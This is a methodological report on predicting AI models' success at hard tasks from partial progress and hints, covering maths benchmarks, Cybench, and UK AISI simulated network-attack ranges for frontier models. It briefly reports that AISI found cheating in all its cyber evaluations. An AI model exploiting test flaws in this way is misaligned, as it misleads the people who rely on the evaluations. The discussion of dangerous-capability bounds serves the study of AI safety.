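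Excluding flagged grading errors, the range is 24–37%. A review by GPT-5.5 flagged 22–29% of each model's composition gap as grading errors. For example, the software could not read a correct answer, or the reference answer was garbled. The range is uncertain because the review often disagreed with a human audit. On the 74 problems that both covered, the humans found 20 grading errors, and the review flagged only six of those. Together they flagged 29 of the 74 problems, or 39%.

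Two of the researchers audited 100 problems that MilestoneRL never solved. They judged that the roadmap lacked a necessary step in 50 cases and that grading was at fault in 26. They agreed in only 18 cases that the model had everything it needed and failed to combine it.

Even these 18 problems were mostly solved in later attempts. When MilestoneRL tried them again, it solved 11, six of them with no help. The team later gave the roadmaps and answers to Qwen3-8B and graded its responses by hand. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems had defective reference answers. The audited model was no longer available, so the Qwen3-8B result shows that most of the 18 were within reach of a model of that size, but not that MilestoneRL could have solved as many.

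One clear failure remained. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones of a geometry problem in all eight attempts, but still got the final area wrong all eight times when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b was right six times out of eight. On a second problem, Qwen3-8B was right once in eight attempts and gpt-oss-20b was right every time. Models can therefore fail to combine steps they can solve separately, but the audit does not support a rate of such failures near 33–48%.

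The size of the composition gap also depends on how finely the roadmap divides the problem. The original roadmaps had about two tested milestones per problem. When a second teacher model, Inkling, wrote roadmaps for 39 of the problems with about seven milestones each, gpt-oss-20b solved every milestone on only two problems, down from 35. Its composition gap shrank from 12 problems to one because nearly all of the failures were reclassified under categories for missing skills. The number of problems it solved with help hardly depends on which model wrote the roadmap or how detailed it was.

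### Solving the parts as a prediction

Qwen3-8B-Base solved every milestone on 306 problems but solved only 76 whole problems without help. Counting every problem with all its milestones solved as solvable would therefore have greatly overestimated the model's success on this set. However, this comparison is not a fair test of the milestone estimate, because the milestones leave out the final step.

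The same assumption could also make the estimates too low. The team repeated the test on 35 problems from MATH500, another public set of competition problems. Qwen3-8B solved 16 of them unaided, but it did not solve all the milestones of any of the 35. Each of the 16 had at least one milestone that the model failed in all eight attempts, so multiplying the raw success rates would have given an estimate of zero. In the main set, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 35 problems unaided even though it failed at least one milestone of each problem on every attempt. As in the agent tasks, the model may have taken another route, or the software may have rejected good milestone answers.

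OracleLadder measured something close to the missing factor, which is how often a model finishes once it has the milestone answers. MilestoneRL finished 19.5% of attempts with those answers and 10.6% without help. Multiplying the rate with answers by the milestone success rates for each problem would give a prediction to compare with the unaided rate. The paper does not do this, but the team says it has released the results for all six models. With eight attempts per condition, each problem's rates would be very noisy, but an average over 354 problems could show whether the predictions are too high or too low. They would probably tend to be too high, because the model gets the roadmap along with the answers.

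### Why more help can lower success

Estimates based on help assume that success rises with more help, and on average it usually does. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on about 8,000 training problems, with four attempts at each hint level. Without hints, the model failed about 26% of them, and this share fell as the hints approached the full solution.

The pattern is less regular on individual problems. Every model in OracleLadder solved some problems unaided that it then failed with the roadmap, from 4 for Llama 3.3 70B to 21 for OutcomeRL. Many of these reversals are probably chance, since a model with a one-in-eight success rate on a problem fails eight attempts in a row 34% of the time. The drop from 17 to 15 AIME problems solved when the model received the answers as well is probably chance too. The share of correct attempts rose, but the successes were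 spread over fewer problems.

Other reversals are less likely to be due to chance. The roadmap from the wrong problem cut MilestoneRL's count from 96 to 78, so irrelevant help can do harm. Errors in the help can also lead a model to wrong answers. One roadmap wrongly treated x = 1 as a root of a parabola, and the mistake carried into later milestone answers. Qwen3-8B followed those answers and failed all eight attempts, while gpt-oss-20b often detected the contradiction and was right in seven.

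Even correct help can make a problem harder, since using someone else's code is a different task from writing your own. In a small coding trial, Qwen3-8B passed 6.5% of attempts alone, 41% with a plan, and 89% with both a plan and working helper functions. But on one of the ten problems, it passed seven of eight attempts with the plan and two of eight when it also had the functions.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model increasingly long portions of a reasoning model's work on competition problems. On only 25–32% of the problems, once the model had succeeded with one portion, it also succeeded with every longer one. On the rest, it sometimes failed with a longer portion after succeeding with a shorter one, which Fan and colleagues attribute partly to distracting material. Chance could also produce much of this pattern. A model with a 95% success rate at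 each of 20 lengths, given one attempt at each, will fail at least once 64% of the time.

The smallest amount of help that leads to success is therefore an unstable measurement. It depends on luck and on which hints the evaluator wrote, and a model that fails with a given hint may succeed with less help.

### Selecting problems by failure

From 1,024 problems with valid roadmaps, the team built the main set by keeping those that Qwen3-8B-Base failed in all eight attempts, even though it solved each milestone at least once. They then removed problems with only one tested milestone. Because the team selected for success on milestones and failure on the full problem, the 33–48% cannot be the rate for maths problems in general. On the AIME and MATH500 problems, which the team selected only for failure, the composition gap contained one problem out of 38 and none out of 35. The roadmaps for these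 problems also had more milestones, about five each.

Selecting problems that a model has failed also selects some that it failed by bad luck, as with the few coding tasks that Nguyen's agents solved only after eight failures. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 problems in 5% of attempts. It will fail about 663 of them eight times in a row, then solve about 223 of those in eight new attempts, without any help or improvement. An evaluator who gave hints only in the second round could easily credit the hints with those 223 solutions.

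This happened in OracleLadder, where Qwen3-8B-Base failed all 354 problems in the screening but solved 76 of them unaided in the main test. The main test's longer answer limit (16,384 tokens instead of 4,096) explains little of the change, since the model solved 64 in a separate run at the old limit. Much of the change comes from new attempts and from some reference answers that the team repaired after the screening.

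The team's fresh unaided attempts are the right baseline for judging the help, but the count of problems that "needed" the roadmap is too high. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 50 problems with the roadmap that it had failed unaided. It also failed 19 with the roadmap that it had solved unaided, so the net gain of 31 is a better measure of the roadmap's effect.

The token limit greatly affected the stronger models' results. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 141 problems at the shorter limit, counting every level of help, and 143 with no help at the longer limit. An evaluator who used only the shorter limit would have recorded many problems as needing help when the model could have solved them alone with more tokens.

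The definition of "solved" also limits the test. Of the 96 problems solved without help in MilestoneRL, 31 were solved in only one of eight attempts, and only 26 in five or more. Zero successes in eight attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%, so the test cannot distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.01% one.

### Weak models with help and strong models without

Testing weak models with help would be more useful as an early warning if the problems they solve with help were the ones that stronger models later solve alone. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* compares OutcomeRL and MilestoneRL problem by problem, but it does not directly test whether this is the case.

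| MilestoneRL's result | Problems | OutcomeRL solved without help |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without help | 96 | 84 (88%) |
| Solved only with the roadmap | 47 | 13 (28%) |
| Solved only with the roadmap and answers | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Never solved | 189 | 4 (2%) |

OutcomeRL solved 26% of the problems that MilestoneRL solved only with help, and 2% of those MilestoneRL never solved. In the reverse comparison, MilestoneRL solved 14% and 2%. Success with help was therefore a good sign that a problem was nearly within reach. But part of the difference comes from problems with defective reference answers, which neither model can solve. The two models also share a base model and are about equally strong, so the table cannot show how a much stronger model would do.

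Failure with full help was not a reliable sign that a problem was far out of reach, because gpt-oss-20b solved most of the problems that Qwen3-8B failed even with that help, and did so unaided. Qwen3-8B failed 20 of the 38 AIME problems at every level of help. In its own screening, gpt-oss-20b failed only nine of the 38, so it must have solved at least 11 of those 20. By the same reasoning, it solved at least nine of the 13 MATH500 problems that Qwen3-8B never solved.

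The released results should allow a fuller check. After removing the defective reference answers, someone could compare how much help Qwen3-8B-Base or Llama 3.3 70B needed on each problem with whether gpt-oss-20b or DeepSeek-V3.1 solved it alone.

Further training can also close the gap between helped and unaided success. *POPE* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model a short opening section of a hard problem's solution, just long enough for the model to succeed once. The model then trains on the problem with and without that section, and gradually learns to solve problems without help that ordinary reinforcement learning had not taught it to solve. Because the model trains on those same problems, this does not show that it was close to solving them before the training.

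### Forecasting accuracy from partial solutions

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, come closest to a calibration test. They used small models' scores with hints to forecast larger models' scores without them. Some hints showed the first part of a worked solution, and others showed all of it with some of the words hidden. In both cases the final answer was missing. The team then fitted one curve to all the scores:

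accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. F, L and A set the floor and the limits of the curve. More help has the same effect as a larger model, and β₁ and β₂ determine how much help is equivalent to a given increase in C. To forecast a larger model's unaided accuracy, the team entered its size and set H to zero.

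Across several model families and three benchmarks, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted only to unaided scores. In one case, the unaided curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by three points. The hinted forecast averages two kinds of hint whose errors can be in opposite directions. On one set of models, forecasts based on hiding words were much too low, and those based on showing the first part were much too high.

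These forecasts predict a larger model's average score on a benchmark, not the chance that a given model solves a given problem. The main results exclude benchmarks where every model in a family scored zero, so the median error does not cover false alarms on those benchmarks.

The curve can also be very inaccurate at low success rates. In one version of the method, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped to choose each word. The fitted curve never fell below 2.5%, but the small models' unaided accuracy was between 0.5% and 2%, so the curve overestimated it by up to a factor of five.

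Hints worked better for ranking models. van Adrichem and colleagues tested seven models with unaided accuracies between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME problems, using 4,096 attempts per problem to establish their true order. A single hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five unaided attempts. The ranking was most accurate when the hints showed around 70% of the solution, and much less accurate when they showed all of it.

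## Security tasks that later models completed unaided

Like the maths tests, security testing allows weaker and stronger models to be compared on the same tasks, but over time. Evaluators recorded how far models got on tasks that none could finish, and later models have since finished some of them. In the best-documented case, a model released in February 2026 completed half the steps of a simulated network attack on average, and a stronger model completed the whole attack in April. The earlier average was a reasonable warning that completion might be close, but it was very weak evidence of how often the earlier model itself would have succeeded.

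### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" for models to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's charts mark larger milestones, and The Decoder describes the ninth and last as full takeover of the network. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-defended company.

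Each run had a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had ten runs each of up to 10 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had 15 runs each of up to 10 million tokens, with five up to 100 million. GPT-5.3-Codex had ten runs of up to 10 million tokens, with five up to 100 million. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had ten runs each of up to 100 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, add that the software showed models whether they had finished the attack, but not how far they had got.

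Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | at least 19 | 6 of 10 |

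A checkpoint is a saved version of a model that is still in training or revision. The "at least 19" comes from the six completions, which alone contribute 192 steps over ten runs, or 19.2 per run. For GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder reported two completions in ten runs, based on AISI's first results. AISI's later post gives three and does not explain the change.

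### What an average of 16 steps can mean

Very different patterns of runs can average half the steps completed, so that average alone does not imply a moderate chance of success. The completion rates below are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts.

| What happens in the runs | Average steps | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half fail at the first step and half finish | 16 | 50% |
| Every step succeeds 95.3% of the time | 16 | 22% |
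| The model always passes 16 steps and never passes step 17 | 16 | 0% |
| The model never fails, but its tokens run out after 16 steps | 16 | 0%, or 100% with twice the tokens |

The 95.3% comes from the constant-failure-rate model used for long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and the first failure ends the run, the average number of steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

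This equals 16 when p is about 0.953, and the chance of completing all 32 steps, p³², is then about 22%.

A model that averages 16 of 32 steps can complete at most half of its runs, since each completed run contributes 32 steps, but its completion rate could be anywhere from zero to that limit. Suppose a model that otherwise always stops after step 16 gets past step 17 in 1% of runs and then always finishes. Its completion rate is 1%, but its average rises only from 16 to 16.16, which is too small a change to detect in ten runs. For a dangerous task, the difference between a 0% and a 1% completion rate could matter a great deal.

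Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs. This result is consistent with a hard barrier, but a model with a 22% completion rate would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. The chance of such a model failing twenty out of twenty runs would be below 1%.

Knowing where each run stopped would distinguish the two patterns more quickly. If the success rate per step were constant, about three runs in ten would stop before completing eight steps, and about two would finish. If there were a hard barrier, all ten would stop after step 16. But AISI's written results give only the average for Opus 4.6.

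There is some evidence that the token budget was part of the problem. McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on this range and found that average progress had levelled off for two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint. For the other three, including Opus 4.6, it was still rising at 100 million tokens, so some Opus runs were probably still making progress when the budget ran out. But the study counted a curve as rising if it gained at least one percentage point, only a third of a step, per tenfold increase in tokens.

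Multiplying the stage success rates from these ten runs would just reproduce the observed rate of zero. A real milestone estimate would need new runs that start from the later stages of the attack.

### The runs that finished

The first Mythos Preview results allow a rough test of the same arithmetic, because AISI could observe that model's completion rate. If every step had the same success rate, an average of 22 steps would imply a success rate of 97.6% per step and a completion rate of 46%. If step 17 were instead the only step the model could fail, it would have to pass that step in 37.5% of runs to average 22, so its completion rate would also be 37.5%.

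The observed rate was 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%, so it does not rule out either pattern. The unsuccessful runs are slightly more informative. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three completed runs took 96 of these, so the other seven averaged 17.7, compared with about 13.5 under the constant-rate model. GPT-5.5 had a similar overall average, and its eight unsuccessful runs averaged about 19.5, based on its first reported count of two completions.

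Failures therefore seem to have come later in the attack than a constant rate would predict, which would happen if most runs got past the early steps and then met something much harder. If Opus 4.6 failed in the same way, its completion rate was probably below 22%. This is suggestive at best, because the two models had only 15 unsuccessful runs between them and the averages are rounded.

Success on shorter tests would have been an even worse guide to the completion rate. AISI also gives models capture-the-flag tasks, in which they exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. An evaluator who used 73% as the success rate for each of the 32 steps would have predicted one completion in about 24,000 attempts. The observed completion rate of 30% requires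 an average success rate of about 96% per step. Most steps of the network attack are evidently much easier than an expert-level capture-the-flag task, and the attack is difficult because it requires so many steps in sequence.

In July 2026, AISI also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is not clear whether any of the full completions depended on cheating. A model that finishes by exploiting a flaw in the test demonstrates less hacking ability than one that finishes without it, and its success does not show whether earlier models were close to finishing in the intended way.

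AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", involves an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial equipment. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A prediction based on the April failure that completion was far off would have been wrong within weeks.

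The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" six times and the earlier one three times, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint's completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that it was stronger.

### Cybench with and without guidance

A set of smaller tasks could show whether partial progress identifies which tasks models will complete first, which a network attack cannot do because it is a single task. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, with and without guidance, on 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions.

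In the guided runs, the agent answered a series of smaller questions, or subtasks, the last of which asked for the flag. Because this last question was the same as the original task, Zhang and colleagues could compare guided and unguided success directly. They also recorded the share of subtasks that each model answered correctly. The results come from single attempts by models that are now long out of date.

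| Model | Tasks solved unguided, out of 40 | Tasks solved with guidance | Subtasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 29% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 21% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8% |

Guidance helped surprisingly little. The eight models solved 31 tasks between them without it and 35 with it, and three models did slightly worse with guidance. Zhang and colleagues then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task, using four versions of the agent software. Guidance had a clearer advantage in these runs, with 64 successes against 51 without it, and it did at least as well as no guidance in all eight combinations of model and software.

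Guided and unguided runs differed in their turn limits as well as their questions. An unguided agent had 15 turns for the whole task, while a guided one had five for each subtask. A guided agent could therefore take up to 25 turns on a task with five subtasks, and the extra turns could account for some guided successes. But it had only five turns for the final step, which may be why some models did worse with guidance.

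The questions also gave away information. In one task, the third question named the file the agent had to find for the second. GPT-4o got the second question wrong in one run and still captured the flag. A milestone estimate that required every answer in order would have counted that run as a failure, as it would many of the successful runs Højmark and colleagues studied.

How often agents submitted answers affected their subtask scores. GPT-4o submitted answers to 49% of subtasks and o1-preview to 78%, but their answers were correct at nearly the same rate (58% and 60%). GPT-4o still solved more whole tasks than o1-preview, both with and without guidance. Ranking these two models by subtask score would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Across all eight models, the rank correlation with unguided success was about 0.83 for subtask scores and 0.67 for guided success. One or two more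 solved tasks could easily change these figures.

Success with guidance identified some harder tasks that models might next solve unaided. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task in competition. Without guidance, models solved no task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but with guidance they solved one that had taken 52 minutes and another that had taken two hours and three minutes. Even with guidance, no model solved the hardest task, which had taken nearly 25 hours.

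The 52-minute figure is a guess. The organisers announced the first solutions 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition, and Zhang and colleagues assumed the organisers had released the task at the four-hour mark. So the task might have been much harder for the human teams than the benchmark suggests.

Testing whether these tasks were solved before the others requires knowing when a model first solved each one unguided, which scores for the whole benchmark don't show. Later models have become much better at this kind of work. In AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones, each rated at more than eight hours for a human expert, every time. But results from a model that solves nearly everything don't show which tasks were solved first, because it solves both the tasks that earlier models had solved only with guidance and those they had failed altogether,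 so the useful results are from models that solved around half the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues published their code, data and run logs, so a task-by-task comparison should be possible. It would have to show that guided success is a better predictor than human solving time of the order in which later models solved the tasks. Human solving time was already a strong predictor in 2024, when models solved most of the tasks that took humans 11 minutes or less and none that took longer.

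Later models may also have been trained on solutions to some of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce the chance that models had seen the tasks in training, but they also preferred competitions with detailed public solutions and added a working solution for every task. If later models solved the best-documented tasks first, the order would reflect their exposure to solutions as well as how close the 2024 models had come to solving each task.

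### OpenAI's ranges with hints

In July 2025, OpenAI published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, for ChatGPT agent. It describes two simulated attacks, one on the network of a small online shop and the other a deliberately easier exercise with two machines. Models tried both with three levels of help, first receiving only the goal and basic access, then a rough plan, and finally part of the code needed to solve the task. OpenAI ran 30 trials at each level for the shop and 16 for the easier exercise.

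No model completed either attack alone or with the plan. With the partial code, OpenAI o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent all completed both with high accuracy. All three models needed the same amount of help on both tasks, although OpenAI had designed one task to be easier. An evaluator could not have used these levels of help to tell which model was strongest or which task would be completed unaided first. A plan gives much less help than working code, and the important differences may lie between the two, as with the finer levels of hints in the maths tests.

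Zero observed successes also did not rule out a high pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which was OpenAI's main measure for the first two levels. Zero successes in 30 trials is compatible with a success rate of up to about 12% per attempt, which would give a pass@12 of 77%. For the easier exercise, which had only 16 trials, the upper limits are 21% per attempt and 94% for pass@12.

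Unaided models did not get very far into the shop's network. With the plan, they reliably passed two more milestones but stopped well short of the goal. On the easier exercise, ChatGPT agent also got further with the plan, in some cases more reliably than the other two models.

OpenAI called these milestones only a rough measure of progress, for good reason. It left out some necessary steps because the grading software could not easily detect them, so multiplying the success rates for the remaining steps would tend to overestimate end-to-end success. ChatGPT agent also passed one milestone more often than the other models, probably by guessing the answer rather than breaking into the system that held it. A milestone passed by guessing may not bring the agent closer to the goal. Even when the models found a genuine password, they sometimes lacked the login details needed to use it.

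Later unaided results on these two scenarios would show whether ChatGPT agent's extra progress with the plan was an early sign of success. They could not show whether the level of help a task needs predicts the order in which models complete tasks unaided, because both tasks needed the same level.

### What a later success can show

A later model's success can help show whether partial progress indicated the order in which models would first complete the tasks, but not how likely the earlier model was to succeed. Mythos Preview completed three of its first ten runs, but Opus 4.6 could have had a true completion rate of 10%, 0.1% or zero. Mythos Preview's success does show that the attack was possible in AISI's test environment, so Opus 4.6 did not fail because the task was broken.

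Testing whether partial progress predicts the order in which later models solve tasks requires many tasks that the earlier model never finished, with different amounts of partial progress. Suppose an older model fails 40 tasks alone but solves 20 of them with hints. If a newer model then solves 15 of those 20 unaided and only five of the rest, success with hints was a useful predictor. If it solves ten in each group, success with hints did not predict which tasks it would solve. The evaluator has to count the unsolved tasks in both groups, because a list of successes alone would make almost any sign of progress look predictive.

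AISI's two simulated attacks are far too few to compare predicted with observed success rates, and they give conflicting evidence about what partial progress predicts. The attack on which Opus 4.6 had averaged half the steps was completed about two months after that model's release. The one in which Mythos Preview had got stuck was completed about a month after that model's announcement. The comparison of two closely related models on 354 maths problems is stronger evidence that success with help can identify tasks that models can almost complete unaided, but those two models were about equally capable.

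The two models also need equal conditions. GPT-4o had at most 10 million tokens per run on AISI's network attack, while Mythos Preview had 100 million, so the difference in their results reflects both better ability and a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets. Otherwise, a success can appear to come from the new model's better ability when the old model might have completed the task with more tokens.

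An evaluator has to run the earlier model again to learn its success rate. A hundred more runs of Opus 4.6 at the full budget would use up to ten billion tokens. If all of them failed, the upper limit on the model's completion rate would fall from 31% to about 3%. That would rule out the 22% implied by a constant step rate, but not a rate of 1%.

This could take less work using the stronger model's successful runs. An evaluator could save the state of the network at several points in a run that Mythos Preview completed, then start Opus 4.6 from each one. This would measure the later stages that Opus 4.6 rarely or never reached on its own. However, Opus 4.6 would still be starting from prepared states, and Mythos Preview might leave the network in better order than Opus 4.6 would. The estimate could therefore be too high, for the same reason that GPT-3.5 did much better from a human's program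 than from its own.

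## Whether accuracy on easy tasks carries over to the hardest

A later model's success on a hard task does not reveal how often an earlier model would have succeeded. Evaluators who report a milestone estimate for a task the agent has never completed are therefore relying on how well such estimates did on easier tasks. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The estimates matched the observed success rates on easy tasks.
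2. Hard tasks differ from easy ones only in having lower success rates.
3. The relative error of the estimates does not grow as success rates fall.

If all three are true, an estimate of one in a million is off by about the same factor as the earlier estimates of 20% or 50% were.

### How far the match on easy tasks goes

Under idealized grading, nine of the ten estimates by Højmark and colleagues were within about a fifth of the observed rate, but all ten were too low under outcome-based grading. The observed rates on those nine tasks ranged from 20% to 96%, and a rate of one in a million is more than five orders of magnitude below the lowest of them.

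High success rates also leave little room for overestimates. An estimate can't exceed 100%, so it can be at most double the true rate when that rate is 50%, and at most 4% too high when it is 96%. If the true rate is one in a million, the estimate could be up to a million times the true rate. A close match on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method doesn't overestimate.

Besides having lower success rates, the hardest tasks require a change to the method. Højmark's team started the later stages from states the agent had reached. An agent that never passes the first stage leaves no such states, so the evaluator has to build them. The match between predicted and observed success rates on easy tasks is therefore evidence for a version of the method that evaluators can't use on the hardest ones.

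Harder tasks may also differ in how many ways there are to complete them. Højmark and colleagues argue that as tasks grow more complex, a fixed list of milestones captures fewer of these ways. This is plausible, but they did not test it on their ten small tasks, and a weak agent might know only one way to do a hard task.

### The best case for transfer

For some tasks, the evidence from easy tasks would be a good reason to trust a very low estimate. Suppose an evaluator builds a task with six stages, and to finish each stage the agent has to find a long random code that unlocks the next. The agent can't skip a stage, change the order or guess a code. If it passes each stage 10% of the time, it completes the task once in a million attempts.

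The evaluator runs 1,000 attempts at the first stage, and about 100 succeed. Another 1,000 runs start from the saved states of those 100, and the process repeats through all six stages. Because every milestone is necessary and the agent itself reached the starting states, multiplying the six stage success rates gives the end-to-end rate exactly, apart from sampling noise. The relative standard error is about 23%, or somewhat more if the saved states differ in quality. Counting full successes with the same precision would take about 18 million full runs instead of 6,000 partial ones.

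An evaluator could check the procedure on a version with easier puzzles. If the agent passed each stage 90% of the time, its predicted end-to-end success rate would be 53%, which 100 full runs are enough to measure fairly well. If the observed rate matched, that would support the one-in-a-million estimate, because the two versions have the same structure and the same kind of starting states. Few tasks that matter for safety have an easier version that resembles them this closely.

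### How a small error becomes a large one

Outside this best case, an error too small to notice on an easy task can make the estimate for a hard one badly wrong. Such an error can arise when an agent succeeds by a route the milestones don't cover. Suppose that in 1% of runs, an agent gets into a system by guessing a common password, however hard the planned route is. If the planned route works in 50% of runs on an easy task, the estimate is 50% and the true rate is 51%. An evaluator would need about 20,000 full runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if the estimate had no sampling error. If the planned route works once in a million runs on a hard task, the true rate is still about 1%, so the estimate is about 10,000 times too low.

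An evaluator can find the missed route with less work by grading every full run by both rules, as Højmark's team did, and checking which runs succeeded without following the plan. If the route works in 1% of runs, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such success. But a route that works only once in 10,000 runs would still make the true rate on the hard task about 100 times the estimate, and 300 full runs would miss it 97% of the time.

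The relative error stays the same on harder tasks only if success by the missed routes becomes rarer at the same rate as success by the planned one. This could happen if every route depends on the same skill, but it won't if the missed route is a lucky guess or a flaw in the test environment, since success by either doesn't get much rarer as the intended work gets harder.

Errors in the stage rates also multiply. The table gives the ratio of the estimate to the true rate when every stage rate is wrong by the same percentage.

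| Error in each stage rate | 2 stages | 4 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 5% too low | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5% too high | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.63 | 2.65 |
| 20% too high | 1.44 | 2.07 | 6.19 | 38 |

Underestimating each stage's success rate by 5% would be hard to notice on a short task. With two stages and a true end-to-end rate of 50%, the estimate would be 45%, while the observed rate from 100 full runs has a standard error of five percentage points. With twenty stages, the same error per stage would make the estimate just over a third of the true rate.

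The errors compound like this only if they are in the same direction. If each stage rate is equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low, the estimate for ten stages will typically be off by a factor of about two. But errors that all have one source are quite likely to be in the same direction. For example, human-written starting states could make every later stage easier for the agent than it would be in a full run.

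A shared hidden cause, such as whether the agent interprets the instructions correctly at the start, also distorts estimates of low success rates more than high ones. If the agent interprets the instructions correctly with probability r, and this alone determines whether it passes each of a task's four stages, then multiplying the stage success rates measured from fresh starts gives r⁴, although the true rate is r.

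| r | Milestone estimate (r⁴) | True rate | True rate ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

A check with 100 full runs would easily reveal the problem on a task where r is 0.9, but probably not on one where r is 0.99. An evaluator who checked only very easy tasks could therefore conclude that the stages were independent and report an estimate 1,000 times too low for a hard task.

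Starting each stage from a state that a run reached solves this problem if the saved run preserves the hidden cause. Every run that passed the first stage has the right interpretation, so it passes the other three, and the product is r × 1 × 1 × 1. The close match on the ten tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether estimates from fresh, human-built states would have this fault.

### Forty failures at four milestones

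Conclusions go furthest beyond the data when every stage run fails. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a four-milestone task from Google DeepMind's 2024 study. Two models had each failed all forty stage runs on this task, ten at each milestone. DeepMind's upper bound on the chance of success in a single full trial is just below one in 2,700.

If an agent's success rate were exactly one in 2,700, it would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent trials. DeepMind's paper gives no guarantee for repeated trials, and the reanalysis examines what conclusions the record can support if an agent makes many attempts.

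The answer depends on what a failure erases. The reanalysis counts each try at a single milestone as one attempt. Under full reset, a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it has to pass all four milestones in a row. Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed and repeats only the one it failed. If the agent passes each of k milestones with a small probability p, and success within B attempts is still unlikely, the chance of completing the task is roughly

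full reset: B × pᵏ

full retention: (B × p)ᵏ / k!

With four milestones, making ten times as many attempts raises the risk about tenfold under full reset and about ten-thousandfold under full retention.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An agent that passed every milestone in 8.8% of runs would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty, so forty failures don't rule out a success rate that high.

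| What a failure erases | Attempts with a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress | 185 |
| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

The 185 comes from a computer-assisted proof, and a simpler bound that can be derived by hand gives 169. The limit under full reset is 166, counted in full trials from the beginning.

The same forty failures thus support a limit of either 185 attempts or 10, depending entirely on what is assumed about the deployed agent. If an agent with an 8.8% rate kept its progress and made 185 attempts, it would be more than 99.9% likely to complete the task.

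Real agents probably fall between the two rules. An agent that steals a password can usually use it again after a later step fails, but it may lose its connection to the server and have to break in again. Over many attempts, the main obstacle is the longest stretch the agent must pass without a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the most efficient test uses most of its runs on such stretches and very few on those the agent would eventually get through anyway.

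Full retention also requires far more evidence than full reset. To show that a four-milestone task has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being completed in a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 stage runs without a success under full reset, and about 16 million under full retention.

### What the transport assumption adds

Both limits depend on the transport assumption that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment. This must be true after every possible history, not just on average, and the history includes anything the agent remembers from earlier attempts or hears from a user.

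Learning from failure would violate the assumption. An agent might always fail a stage on its first four tries, read the error messages each time, and pass on the fifth. An evaluator who starts ten fresh runs and allows one try in each would record ten failures. A deployed agent that keeps its notes and progress would complete all four stages in 20 attempts, which is twice the limit of 10 but far fewer than 185.

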